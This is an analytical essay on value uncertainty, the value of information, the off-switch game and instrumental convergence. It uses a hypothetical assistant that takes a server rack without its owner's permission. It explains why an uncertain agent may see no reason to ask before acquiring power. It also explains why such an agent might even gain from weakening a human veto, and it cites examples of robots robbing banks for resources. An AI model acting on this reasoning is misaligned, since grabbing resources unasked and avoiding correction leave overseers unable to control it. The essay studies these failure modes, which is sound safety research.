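# When an AI uncertain of its values has no reason to ask before acquiring power

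## The agent, its uncertainty and the claim about power

An artificial agent has value uncertainty when it does not know exactly which goals it ought to pursue and instead assigns probabilities to several candidates. Some AI safety researchers want to build agents with this uncertainty because they expect such agents to consult people before doing anything drastic. One small case is enough to raise the narrower question of whether these agents would also consult people before gathering resources and control for themselves.

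The owner of a research company goes away for a week and leaves an AI assistant in charge of her computers. She wants it to finish one project, but her note doesn't make clear whether she means a storm-forecasting model, a search for enzymes that break down plastic, or an animated film for a museum. The assistant could also take control of a nearby rack of servers, and the extra computing power would help with any of the three projects. It has an obvious reason to ask her which project she meant, but it is much less obvious that it has any reason to ask before taking control of the servers.

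### Utility functions, hypotheses and probabilities

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes that someone prefers. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the idea to the seventeenth century, when Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should act to maximise the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Daniel Bernoulli later measured value by an internal quantity, which he called utility, instead of by money. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C), one can treat the agent as maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes.

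The assistant may know exactly what each of its actions would produce and still not know how good the result would be, because it doesn't know which utility function is the owner's. In most textbook problems the uncertainty is about the world instead, as when a gambler knows that she likes money but doesn't know where the ball will land. The assistant has three value hypotheses, one per project, each a utility function that it thinks might be the right one.

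Evidence shifts the probabilities. Suppose the assistant starts with one third on each hypothesis, then finds that the owner downloaded a large archive of satellite images last week. It estimates that the probability of her doing so was 25% if she wanted the forecasting model, 15% if she wanted the enzymes (the images show the company's field sites) and 10% if she wanted the film. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to one. This gives 50%, 30% and 20%, which are its posterior, the probabilities it holds after the evidence so far.

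With a posterior in hand, the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid E)\, U_i(a),$$

where $U_i$ is the $i$-th value hypothesis and $E$ is the evidence. Put some numbers in. Finishing the right project on the present machines is worth 10, finishing it with the extra servers is worth 30, and finishing the wrong project is worth nothing. (The scores under the three hypotheses have to share one scale, or averaging them would make no sense. The example simply stipulates that they do.)

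| Action | Owner wants forecasts (50%) | Owner wants enzymes (30%) | Owner wants film (20%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, present machines | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Enzymes, present machines | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Film, present machines | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Forecasts, extra servers | 30 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Enzymes, extra servers | 0 | 30 | 0 | 9 |
| Film, extra servers | 0 | 0 | 30 | 6 |

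If the assistant hears nothing more from the owner, its best option is to take the servers and start on the forecasting model, which has an expected utility of 15. If it knew which project she meant, it could be sure of getting 30.

### Why make a machine unsure of its purpose

AI research has mostly worked within what Russell calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. This fails when they write down the wrong objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, over and over. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

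A capable machine with a fixed objective would also have a reason to stop people from correcting the mistake, since it can't achieve the objective once somebody switches it off. Russell puts this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line Rohin Shah quotes in a newsletter summary of Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019).

Russell's remedy in that book is a set of three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which for Russell includes commands, requests and permissions, as well as inaction, the things people build and the institutions they live under. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an example. Somebody writes a utility function on a sheet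 of paper, locks it in a safe deposit box and tells the machine to maximise whatever is on the paper. The machine guesses paperclips and begins making them. When the person objects that the paper doesn't mention paperclips, the machine has a reason to stop, because the objection is evidence about what it is trying to maximise.

In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell said he had been looking for a mathematical problem whose solution people would be happy with, no matter how well the machine solved it. A fixed objective fails that test because, if the objective is wrong, a machine that optimises it better does more damage. Russell proposed the assistance game as a problem that passes.

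### The assistance game

The assistance game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring the reward function (which assigns utility at each step) behind someone's observed actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, if these methods are used naively, a robot that watches people in the morning learns to want coffee for itself, which is not what people want from it. They fixed this by putting the human and the robot into one game in which both share the human's reward function.

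The game begins with a random draw of a starting state of the world and a parameter $\theta$, which determines what the human wants. Only the human sees $\theta$, but both players know the probability distribution it was drawn from. At every step, each player picks an action and sees what the other picked, and both receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. Both lose reward when the robot guesses wrong about $\theta$, so the robot has an incentive to learn about it and the human has an incentive to teach, without either behavior having to be specified in advance.

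In the worked example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts by treating every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose it expects the person to make two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third. If it then sees two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and one third, with an average of one sixth. It will get no more evidence, so it acts as though $\theta$ were exactly one sixth. On that estimate, 90 staples are worth 75 and the even mix is worth 50, so it makes staples.

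The person may do better if she doesn't simply make what she prefers. Take $\theta = 0.49$, a very slight preference for staples. Making two staples would give her 1.02 directly, while making one of each would give her only 1.00. But if the robot took her two staples as a sign of a real preference, it would make 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of both, and the total is 51.00. Russell gives these totals in slides on the Future of Life Institute's site (2019), where he also lists what he expects the robot to do in such games: ask questions, ask permission, defer to the human and allow an off-switch.

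In an interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games primarily an analytical tool, a way to write down assumptions about people and machines and see what follows from them. Other researchers have since built working software based on the idea and developed the theory further. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trains an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft without telling it what the structure is. According to its introduction, the usual method of training chatbots, on people's ratings of single replies, discourages clarifying questions, whereas an assistance game rewards them. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version in which the two players interact repeatedly and the assistant learns only from what the human does.

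Deference, in the sense of letting a human decide or accepting a correction or a shutdown, needs a little more argument than asking does. (Hadfield-Menell and Russell modelled it formally as the off-switch game.) Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the informal reasoning with three candidate utility functions, each given a probability of one third. The argument rests on two assumptions: no single outcome comes close to the best attainable under all three candidates, and people tend to act in ways that score fairly well under whichever candidate is right. Suppose the AI leans towards the first candidate and starts to act on it, and its programmers walk towards the shutdown button. That is strong evidence against the first candidate, so the AI moves to 50% on each of the other two. It could pick one and be wrong half the time, choose a compromise that is middling under both,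 or shut down and leave the job to people, who will pursue the right one less skilfully. If the compromise would achieve 50% of what is possible under either candidate, shutting down is better when people can be expected to achieve more than 50%.

The argument there depends heavily on the supposition about outcomes, and Arbital gives the reason for making it. If one outcome did well under every candidate, the AI could bring that outcome about without knowing which candidate was right.

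### The claim

The claim under examination applies the same thought to a step on the way to the goal. *An agent that is unsure which utility function is right has a reason to ask a question only if some answer would change what it does. If every utility function it considers is best served by its having more resources and control, no answer would change its decision to acquire them, and it may go ahead without asking, however uncertain it remains.*

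Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Russell defines it almost the same way for machines of the standard model, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. The servers give the assistant a very small amount of power, and in the table above they triple the score of the right project in every column. The assistant would take them whether the owner replied "forecasts", "enzymes" or "film". It would also take them if its posterior were split evenly among the three projects, or if it put 98% on one and 1% on each of the others. The owner's wishes about the servers themselves would matter only if at least one of the assistant's hypotheses gave a lower score to a week in which it took them over, and none of the three does.

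The assistant spends the whole week trying to give the owner what she wants, and the claim doesn't require it to be hostile to her or bad at reasoning. The claim doesn't depend on the assistant being overconfident either, which makes it awkward for a proposal that relies on uncertainty to keep machines in check. It does depend heavily on the "if" in its second sentence. People who accept that condition usually do so because they think money, computing power and freedom from interference help with nearly any goal.

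### Being uncertain, expecting to learn, having a reason to ask

An agent's uncertainty about what we want leads it to check with us only if two further conditions hold, and either can fail while the agent remains just as uncertain. Discussions of value uncertainty often omit these conditions.

Suppose the owner can never be reached and has left no other records. The assistant is as unsure as before. The entropy of its probabilities, a standard measure of how spread out they are, is about 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three hypotheses. Yet it will act as if it had one fixed utility function, the weighted average of the three it considers possible. The LessWrong post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes the general point that an agent that expects no observation to change its probabilities acts on the weighted average, no matter how uncertain it is. Russell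 likewise writes that uncertainty that nothing can resolve drops out of the problem and leaves a definite, average objective, and that his proposal differs from the standard model only where more evidence about the true objective can still come in.

For that reason the post suggests that people who hope for cautious machines should think about expected information gain in place of uncertainty. In symbols it is

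$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{t+m} \,\|\, P_t)\big],$$

the agent's own forecast of how far its probabilities will have moved $m$ steps from now, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities stands in for another. If the assistant is certain that the owner will name her project tomorrow, its expected information gain is the full 1.49 bits.

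That still doesn't give the agent a reason to ask. She may have scheduled an email that will name the project anyway, in which case the agent only has to wait. Bits also measure how much its beliefs will change, whether or not the change affects a decision. The 1.49 bits that settle which project to start don't change its decision about the servers.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistant that decides whether to ask by comparing two estimates. One is the reward of acting at once. The other is the reward of asking a question, revising its beliefs on the answer and then acting, minus a penalty for asking. For "Which project did you mean?", the owner's assistant would expect 15 from acting at once and 30 from asking first, before the penalty, so it should write to her even if the delay reduced the reward by 10. For "May I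 take over the servers?", it would expect 15 either way, provided that her answer gave it no information about the project, and even the smallest penalty for asking would make it go ahead without her.

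## When a question cannot change the decision

The assistant expects 30 if it asks which project the owner meant and 15 if it doesn't, so a reliable answer is worth 15 to it. Decision theorists call this difference the value of perfect information. We can also use its definition to work out exactly when an answer is worth nothing.

### The value of a perfect answer

An agent that acts unasked takes the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that will first find out which value hypothesis is right can wait and take the best action under that one. The value of perfect information is the difference between what it expects in the two cases:

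$$\mathrm{VPI} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a U(a)\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big].$$

Both expectations use the agent's own probabilities for its value hypotheses.

The same number comes out of a calculation with regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one under a given hypothesis. Write $a^*$ for the action that the agent would take unasked and $p_i$ for the probability of hypothesis $U_i$. Since $a^*$ has the highest expected utility, $\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[U(a^*)]$, and so

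$$\mathrm{VPI} = \sum_i p_i\,\big[\max_a U_i(a) - U_i(a^*)\big].$$

The bracket is the regret of $a^*$ under $U_i$, so the value of a perfect answer is the expected regret of acting without one. Without asking, the assistant would take the servers and start on the forecasting model. The regret is 0 if the owner wanted forecasts and 30 if she wanted enzymes or the film. These three goals have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, so the expected regret is 15.

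No regret can be negative, because $a^*$ can't beat the best action. The sum is therefore zero exactly when $a^*$ is best, or tied for best, under every hypothesis with positive probability. The sum also has a simple ceiling. Let $D$ be the set of hypotheses under which some other action beats $a^*$, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest regret among them. Then

$$\mathrm{VPI} \le P(D)\, r_{\max},$$

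the probability of disagreement times the largest regret.

Suppose the assistant has to decide on Monday whether to take the servers, and the owner will email the name of the project on Tuesday whatever happens. Taking the servers leads to a score of 30 under all three hypotheses, and leaving them alone leads to 10, so the value of perfect information for this decision is zero.

We can add a fourth hypothesis, with a probability of 1%, that the owner strongly objects to machines taking hardware without permission, so that taking the servers would score 500 less than leaving them. The assistant would still take them if it couldn't ask, but a perfect answer is now worth 1% of 500, or 5. An improbable objection can be well worth asking about if ignoring it would do enough damage. But if the assistant gives that objection a probability of zero, the value of asking returns to zero, however strongly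 the owner objects, because the calculation uses only the assistant's beliefs about her.

### Bits, dollars and combined questions

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, developed this kind of calculation in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard complained that people kept trying to measure the importance of uncertainty with Shannon's information theory, which depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same number of bits.

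Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. Without further information, its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal either number. Knowing the cost would raise the expected profit to 28/96, while knowing the rival bid would raise it to 54/96. The company is only one bit more uncertain about the rival bid than about its own cost, yet learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. If the company knows the rival bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out if the price is too low. Knowing its own cost helps much less, because it still can't tell whether a given bid will win.

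No real experiment can be worth more than the clairvoyant's information, so Howard treats the clairvoyant's price as an upper limit on what the company should pay accountants or market researchers. For the servers, that limit is zero. Even if the assistant interviewed the owner for a month or read all her old emails, learning only which of its hypotheses was right would not improve its decision about the servers.

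The restriction to value hypotheses matters because the owner might also know relevant facts, such as that the rack overheats. The assistant would want to hear that even if it knew her utility function perfectly. A question about the servers is worthless in general only if taking them is the best action under every combination of values and facts that the assistant thinks possible.

Howard also found that the two pieces of news together are worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. An agent that considers its questions one at a time can therefore miss the value of asking them together. Suppose taking the rack gains 20, unless the owner has promised it to a client and also minds breaking such promises, in which case it loses 10. The assistant gives each condition a probability of 50%, independently. Acting at once is worth 12.5. If the assistant asks only about the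 promise and learns that there was one, taking the rack is still worth 5, so it goes ahead. The same happens if it asks only whether she minds. Each question alone is worth nothing, but the pair is worth 2.5, because the two answers together identify the one case in four in which the assistant should leave the rack alone. When the value of perfect information is zero, no combination of questions helps.

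### Answers that only shift the odds

Most answers leave some doubt. For an answer $Y$ that can come out in several ways $y$, the value is

$$V(Y) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\mid y\big] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[U(a)\big].$$

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that learning the answer to a question before acting never lowers expected utility if the answer is free. The philosopher Brian Skyrms goes through the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Let $g(y,a)$ be the probability of answer $y$ times the expected utility of action $a$ after that answer. Acting now is worth $\max_a \sum_y g(y,a)$, and acting after the answer is worth $\sum_y \max_a g(y,a)$. Someone who waits for the answer can still pick the same action whatever it is, so waiting can't lower the total. It raises the total unless a single action is best after every possible answer.

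An imperfect answer is worthless if the same action is best whatever the answer is. In an example from Sven Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, two horses are equally likely to win, and a bet on either pays \$1 if the horse wins and costs \$2 if it loses. At even odds, the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a 75% chance of winning in the rain, and the other has a 75% chance in sunshine. An accurate weather report is thus worth 25 cents, the expected profit from betting on the favoured horse. If the weather mattered less, so that the favoured horse had only a 60% chance, the report would be worthless. A bet is profitable on average only if the horse's chance of winning is above two thirds, so the gambler would not bet whatever the forecast, even though it would tell him something about the race.

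Good credited Dennis Lindley, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer, with partly anticipating the result. Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 textbook, *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, has a chapter on problems where the cost of sampling can simply be subtracted. It covers both the value of information and opportunity loss, which decision theorists also call regret. Skyrms adds Leonard Savage's 1954 book and two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s and never published. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected forerunner, a 1931 article in which Hosiasson asked why we prefer probabilities based on more data.

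An answer is "free" only if nobody charges for it and getting it leaves the agent with the same options as before. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. A request for permission can fail the second condition too. If the owner may lock the server room as soon as she reads the question, the assistant could lose the option it is asking about.

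### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this reasoning to a machine that can prevent people from switching it off. A robot is considering an action $a$ that would give a human the utility $U_a$. The human acts on the true value of $U_a$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three choices:

- do $a$ at once, bypassing the human (for instance by disabling the off-switch), for a utility of $U_a$
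- switch itself off, for a utility of 0
- propose $a$ and wait, so that the human can either let it go ahead or switch it off

The robot's aim is to maximise the human's utility. A fully rational human lets it go ahead if $U_a$ is at least zero and switches it off otherwise. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, $U_a$ or 0. The robot's incentive to wait, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

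$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(U_a, 0)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U_a],\, 0\big).$$

This is the formula for the value of perfect information with two actions, doing $a$ and switching off. In this game, deferring to the human amounts to getting a free, perfect answer. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors describe the argument as exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

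It helps to split the robot's expectation into two parts. Let $G$ be the expected benefit from the cases where $a$ is good for the human, and $L$ the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. Then $\mathbb{E}[U_a] = G - L$ and $\mathbb{E}[\max(U_a,0)] = G$, from which it follows that

$$\Delta = \min(G, L).$$

$L$ is the expected regret of acting and $G$ is the expected regret of switching off. If the robot decided alone, it would choose the option with the smaller expected regret. By waiting, it avoids that regret.

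It follows that the incentive to wait is never negative, and that it is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to $a$ being good and some to $a$ being bad. This is the paper's main theorem, and it holds even when the robot is very confident that $a$ is good. Waiting helps because the human's choice depends on $U_a$. If a lightning strike might switch the robot off instead, waiting would yield a random mixture of $U_a$ and 0, and the robot could always do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself.

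Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem by giving the robot a bell-shaped (Gaussian) belief about $U_a$. The incentive to wait grows as the belief spreads out and shrinks as its average moves away from zero. Because a Gaussian has tails in both directions, this belief always leaves some probability that $a$ is harmful, which makes $L$ positive. The claim about power concerns an agent that assigns no probability to $a$ being harmful, so $L$ and the incentive to wait are both zero.

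### Booking the hotel

An example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, which Neth (2025) reworks in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how quickly the incentive to ask can disappear. Rob, a personal assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that she approves a booking worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average, 8 more than booking at once.

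The table uses the same example and changes only the range. The first two rows come from Neth's paper, and the other three follow from the same arithmetic. The entropy column gives the uncertainty in bits, which for an even spread is the base-2 logarithm of the range's width.

| Possible utility of the booking | Entropy (bits) | Book at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 6.64 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
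| −10 to 90 | 6.64 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 60 | 5.93 | 29.5 | 29.508 | 0.008 |
| 0 to 60 | 5.91 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 0 to 600 | 9.23 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

Rob is equally uncertain in the first two rows, but asking is worth sixteen times as much in the first. Rob is most uncertain in the last row, where asking is worth nothing. For a range from $-m$ to $M$, with $M$ at least as large as $m$, the gain from asking is $m^2 / 2(m+M)$. Because $m$, the harmful end of the range, is squared, cutting it from 40 to 1 removes nearly all of the gain.

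The third row satisfies the condition for a strictly positive incentive to wait, so a robot would ask if asking had no downside. But the gain of 0.008 is so small that almost any delay or annoyance would outweigh it. When the gain is exactly zero, asking and acting are tied. The theorem still allows Rob to ask in that case, and a designer could add a small bonus for asking to break the tie. Without the bonus, even the slightest downside to asking makes acting the better choice.

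If we replace the hotel with the server rack, which adds 20 whichever project is right, the assistant is in the position of the last two rows. Even with a thousand possible projects instead of three, which could raise its entropy to almost 10 bits, permission to take the rack would still be worth nothing to it.

### Uncertainty and expected information gain

Michael Cohen's post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* advised thinking about expected information gain instead of uncertainty. Rohin Shah replied that he talks about utility uncertainty because it describes the change a programmer makes to the code, replacing a single known reward function with a distribution over reward functions. He agreed that this makes a difference only while there is something left to learn about the utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why AI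 research had mostly ignored this kind of uncertainty. They think the off-switch matters because the robot can learn from seeing someone press it.

Even an answer about the project itself can be informative without affecting the decision. Suppose the assistant can ask a colleague which project the owner meant, and he names the right one 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time. His answer would provide about 0.013 bits of information on average. But if the assistant initially gives the three projects probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the forecasting model remains the most probable whichever one he names, so the assistant has no reason to ask. If he were right 80% of the time, his answer would be worth 9, because it could change which project the assistant starts.

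Cohen and Shah also discussed how long the learning is likely to last. According to the post, expected information gain falls to zero "pretty fast" as an agent follows its own policy. Shah pointed out that the cited theorem covers only the limit, not the speed. Cohen replied that he believed the total gain over all time steps to be finite. If so, the gain must eventually approach zero, but this doesn't determine how small it is at any particular step. Cohen worried that the agent needs to understand the true utility function well by the time it stops learning much. Shah thought this could be a fairly loose requirement, since a household robot needn't find the optimal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

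Shah's own doubts about utility uncertainty concern where the probabilities come from. It seems hard to him to build a set of hypotheses that is guaranteed to include the true utility function, and to ensure that the agent correctly interprets people's behaviour as evidence about that function. If both problems were solved, he would be content with a superintelligent machine that maximised expected utility, even though it would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such a machine aligned but not corrigible, meaning that it would pursue the right goals without accepting correction.

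His first doubt bears directly on the claim about power. If the agent has its facts right, the true utility function is among those it considers possible, and taking control is the best action under all of them, then taking control is best by the standards of the people it serves. They lose nothing by not being asked, except whatever their true utility function leaves out. The harm comes when the agent has not considered the true function, or has misjudged how that function scores the takeover. It then calculates that asking is worth nothing, but it is badly wrong about the answer it would get.

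### Two ways for deference to fail

Neth is mainly concerned that the off-switch theorem guarantees less than it seems to, even where the human's answer ought to matter. Neth argues that a robot unsure of our preferences might not value learning about them, or might value it but be unsure that it will learn our actual preferences.

Good's theorem holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Designers might instead want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, or one that uses ranges of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support precise numbers. Both kinds of agent sometimes prefer to avoid free information. The first, for instance, may give more weight to the risk of misleading evidence than an expected-utility maximiser would.

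It would also be hard for an AI to be certain that it will apply Bayes' rule correctly. Applying the rule exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that the computation can become unmanageable as problems grow, and even approximating it is NP-hard in general. Any physical machine can also malfunction, and a sophisticated one would presumably know this. Skyrms gives the fanciful example of a prisoner who expects his captor, Khan, to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better not to look at the result.

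Suppose the gambler in the horse race thinks he might read the weather report backwards and bet on the wrong horse, which would lose him \$1.25 on average. The report is worth 25 cents if he reads it properly, so he should refuse to hear it if the chance of a mistake is more than one in six. Neth shows that any doubt at all about following Bayes' rule can make it rational to refuse free information in some decision, but for a given decision the doubt has to be large relative to what is at stake.

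Das reaches a similar conclusion in *The Value of Biased Information* without supposing that the agent reasons badly. Suppose someone is 99% confident that a wall is red, and the only alternative is that it is white and lit by red light. It will look red to her either way. On some philosophical accounts of evidence, seeing it will give her conclusive evidence that it is red, even if it isn't, so she can predict that looking will make her certain. She should now refuse a bet that wins 1 if the wall is red and loses 200 if it is white, but she would accept it after looking. Given her current beliefs, she is better off not looking.

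These are real gaps in the claim that uncertain machines will always defer, but they don't give a machine a reason to ask before acquiring power. When one action is at least as good as every other under every hypothesis, an agent doesn't need precise probabilities or a particular attitude to risk to choose it. Any decision rule that never prefers an action that is worse in every case will let the agent go ahead. The argument that a question is worthless in such a case therefore rests on weaker assumptions than the argument that questions are valuable elsewhere.

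Neth's other reason concerns the human's signal. Take the second row of the hotel table, where the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\epsilon$, because the line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. If Rob binds itself to do what she seems to say, deferring is worth

$$0.9(1-\epsilon)\times 45 - 0.1\,\epsilon \times 5 = 40.5 - 41\epsilon.$$

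Booking without asking is worth 40, so deferring stops being worthwhile once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

Rob's case is consistent with Good's theorem, whose conditions it still satisfies, because the theorem is about learning and deferring is more than learning. A robot that defers also gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. If $\epsilon$ is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening and then deciding for itself is worth exactly 40, since Rob will book regardless of the answer. Even after a refusal, it thinks there is a 16% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and she would gain far more from a hotel she liked than she would lose from one she didn't. A refusal stops changing Rob's choice when $\epsilon$ reaches 1.2%, so above that threshold the answer is worthless, as the weak weather report was.

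How easily this happens depends on how much the robot stood to gain by asking. A robot inclined to act will defer only if $\epsilon$ is below $L/(G+L)$. For the original range of −40 to 60, Rob keeps deferring until almost 31% of Alice's answers are misleading. For −1 to 60, the limit is about one in 3,600. Neth is right that no positive $\epsilon$ guarantees deference, since Rob could always be confident enough to ignore Alice, but the danger is mostly in decisions that the robot already thinks are nearly settled.

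Neth thinks this defeats much of the purpose of the game, which was meant to let people rely on the off-switch without first getting the machine's values right. Whether Rob defers now depends on its starting probabilities, which are presumably as hard to specify correctly as a reward function. If the decision is about a climate intervention that would permanently turn the sky orange, a single confident mistake could be irreversible. One can prove much stronger guarantees by assuming an ideal reasoner and perfectly reliable signals, but real systems may not meet those assumptions.

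Where the robot sees no possible harm in an action, the limit on $\epsilon$ falls to zero. With a range of 0 to 60, Rob would have to treat any refusal as a mistake. Even if Alice rarely errs, binding itself to accept her answer would be worth $30(1-\epsilon)$, less than the 30 it expects from booking at once. An assistant that sees only benefits in taking the server rack would reason the same way about the owner's permission. It has no reason to ask a perfectly reliable owner, and if it thinks she might refuse by mistake, it has a reason to avoid giving her the choice.

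## The argument that every value hypothesis favours acquiring power

In the owner's company, the server rack helps with all three projects because the example stipulates that it does. Anyone who applies the same reasoning to real machines has to argue for that step. The full argument has four premises:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, given its probabilities for its value hypotheses.
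2. Under every one of those hypotheses, more resources lead to a better result.
3. The agent is able to acquire more resources.
4. Asking first takes time, or gives somebody the chance to refuse.

The conclusion is that the agent acquires the resources without asking, however unsure it is about which hypothesis is right. If it expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the weighted average of its utility functions, as *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* pointed out, and since all of those functions rise with resources, their average does too. If it does expect to learn more, it can take the resources now and decide later what to use them for.

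### What a refusal costs

Let $g_i$ be what the agent would gain from the resources if hypothesis $U_i$ were right, and let $r_i$ be the probability that the person it asks would then refuse. An agent that asks and abides by the answer forgoes the resources whenever the answer is no. Compared with acting at once, asking costs it

$$\sum_i p_i\, r_i\, g_i + c,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of $U_i$ and $c$ is the cost of the delay. If every $g_i$ is positive, no term in the sum can be negative, and any chance of refusal is pure loss. When the gain and the chance of refusal are the same under every hypothesis, the sum is just $r \times g$. The rack adds 20 to each project, so if the assistant thinks there is a 25% chance that the owner would say no, asking costs it 5, plus the delay.

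A refusal can help only if some $g_i$ is negative. Suppose again that there is a 1% probability that the owner strongly objects to machines taking hardware, in which case taking the rack would be 500 worse than leaving it. She would certainly refuse if she did object, and would otherwise refuse needlessly a quarter of the time. Asking then avoids an expected loss of 1% × 500 = 5 and forgoes an expected gain of 99% × 25% × 20 = 4.95. The assistant does better by asking, but only by 0.05, and almost any delay would cancel that advantage. The more often an owner refuses needlessly, the less reason the assistant has to ask her, even about something she might care about a great deal.

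The risk that the owner will refuse matters only to an agent that would obey her or that she could physically stop. An agent she could stop would also gain from weakening her ability to stop it.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) generalises this, claiming that people's power to override an agent lowers the expected success of any goal the agent holds as settled, unless the goal itself depends on those people's existence and welfare. By "settled", Clark means that the agent expects an override neither to teach it anything about the goal nor to fix its mistakes in pursuing it. Clark exempts agents that are genuinely uncertain of their objectives, which prefer to defer under the conditions assumed in the off-switch literature.

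The owner's assistant is uncertain of its objective, but with its original three hypotheses it would see no corrective value in a veto over the rack, because a veto would not be right under any of them. So it has the same incentives as Clark's settled agent when it decides about hardware, even though it would willingly defer about which project to start. Clark's exemption protects people only in decisions where the agent's hypotheses disagree.

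### Why resources seem to help with nearly any goal

The premise that more resources lead to a better result goes back to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that systems with harmless goals could still behave harmfully, because advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One drive is to acquire resources, because every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and energy, and an agent can achieve almost any goal better with more of them.

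Omohundro's standard example is a robot that only wants to win at chess. He explains in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. It would therefore have a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

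Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal could keep finding uses for more resources. His example is an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent keeps going if nothing else it could do has a higher expected utility. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to plan better and build stronger defences. Bostrom expects distant resources to become much easier to acquire, because a single self-copying space probe could start a process that colonises much of the observable universe.

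These replies show that extra resources could be worth something to almost any agent, though sometimes very little. The paperclip agent's hundredth check may add only a tiny fraction of a paperclip, so even a slight chance that somebody would mind could outweigh the benefit. In Bostrom's example, the agent expands without limit because doing so has no downside that matters to it.

Bostrom also describes cases where resources aren't worth acquiring. Without efficient technology, an agent may use up more in acquiring them than it gains, and if it starts late, its competitors may already hold them all.

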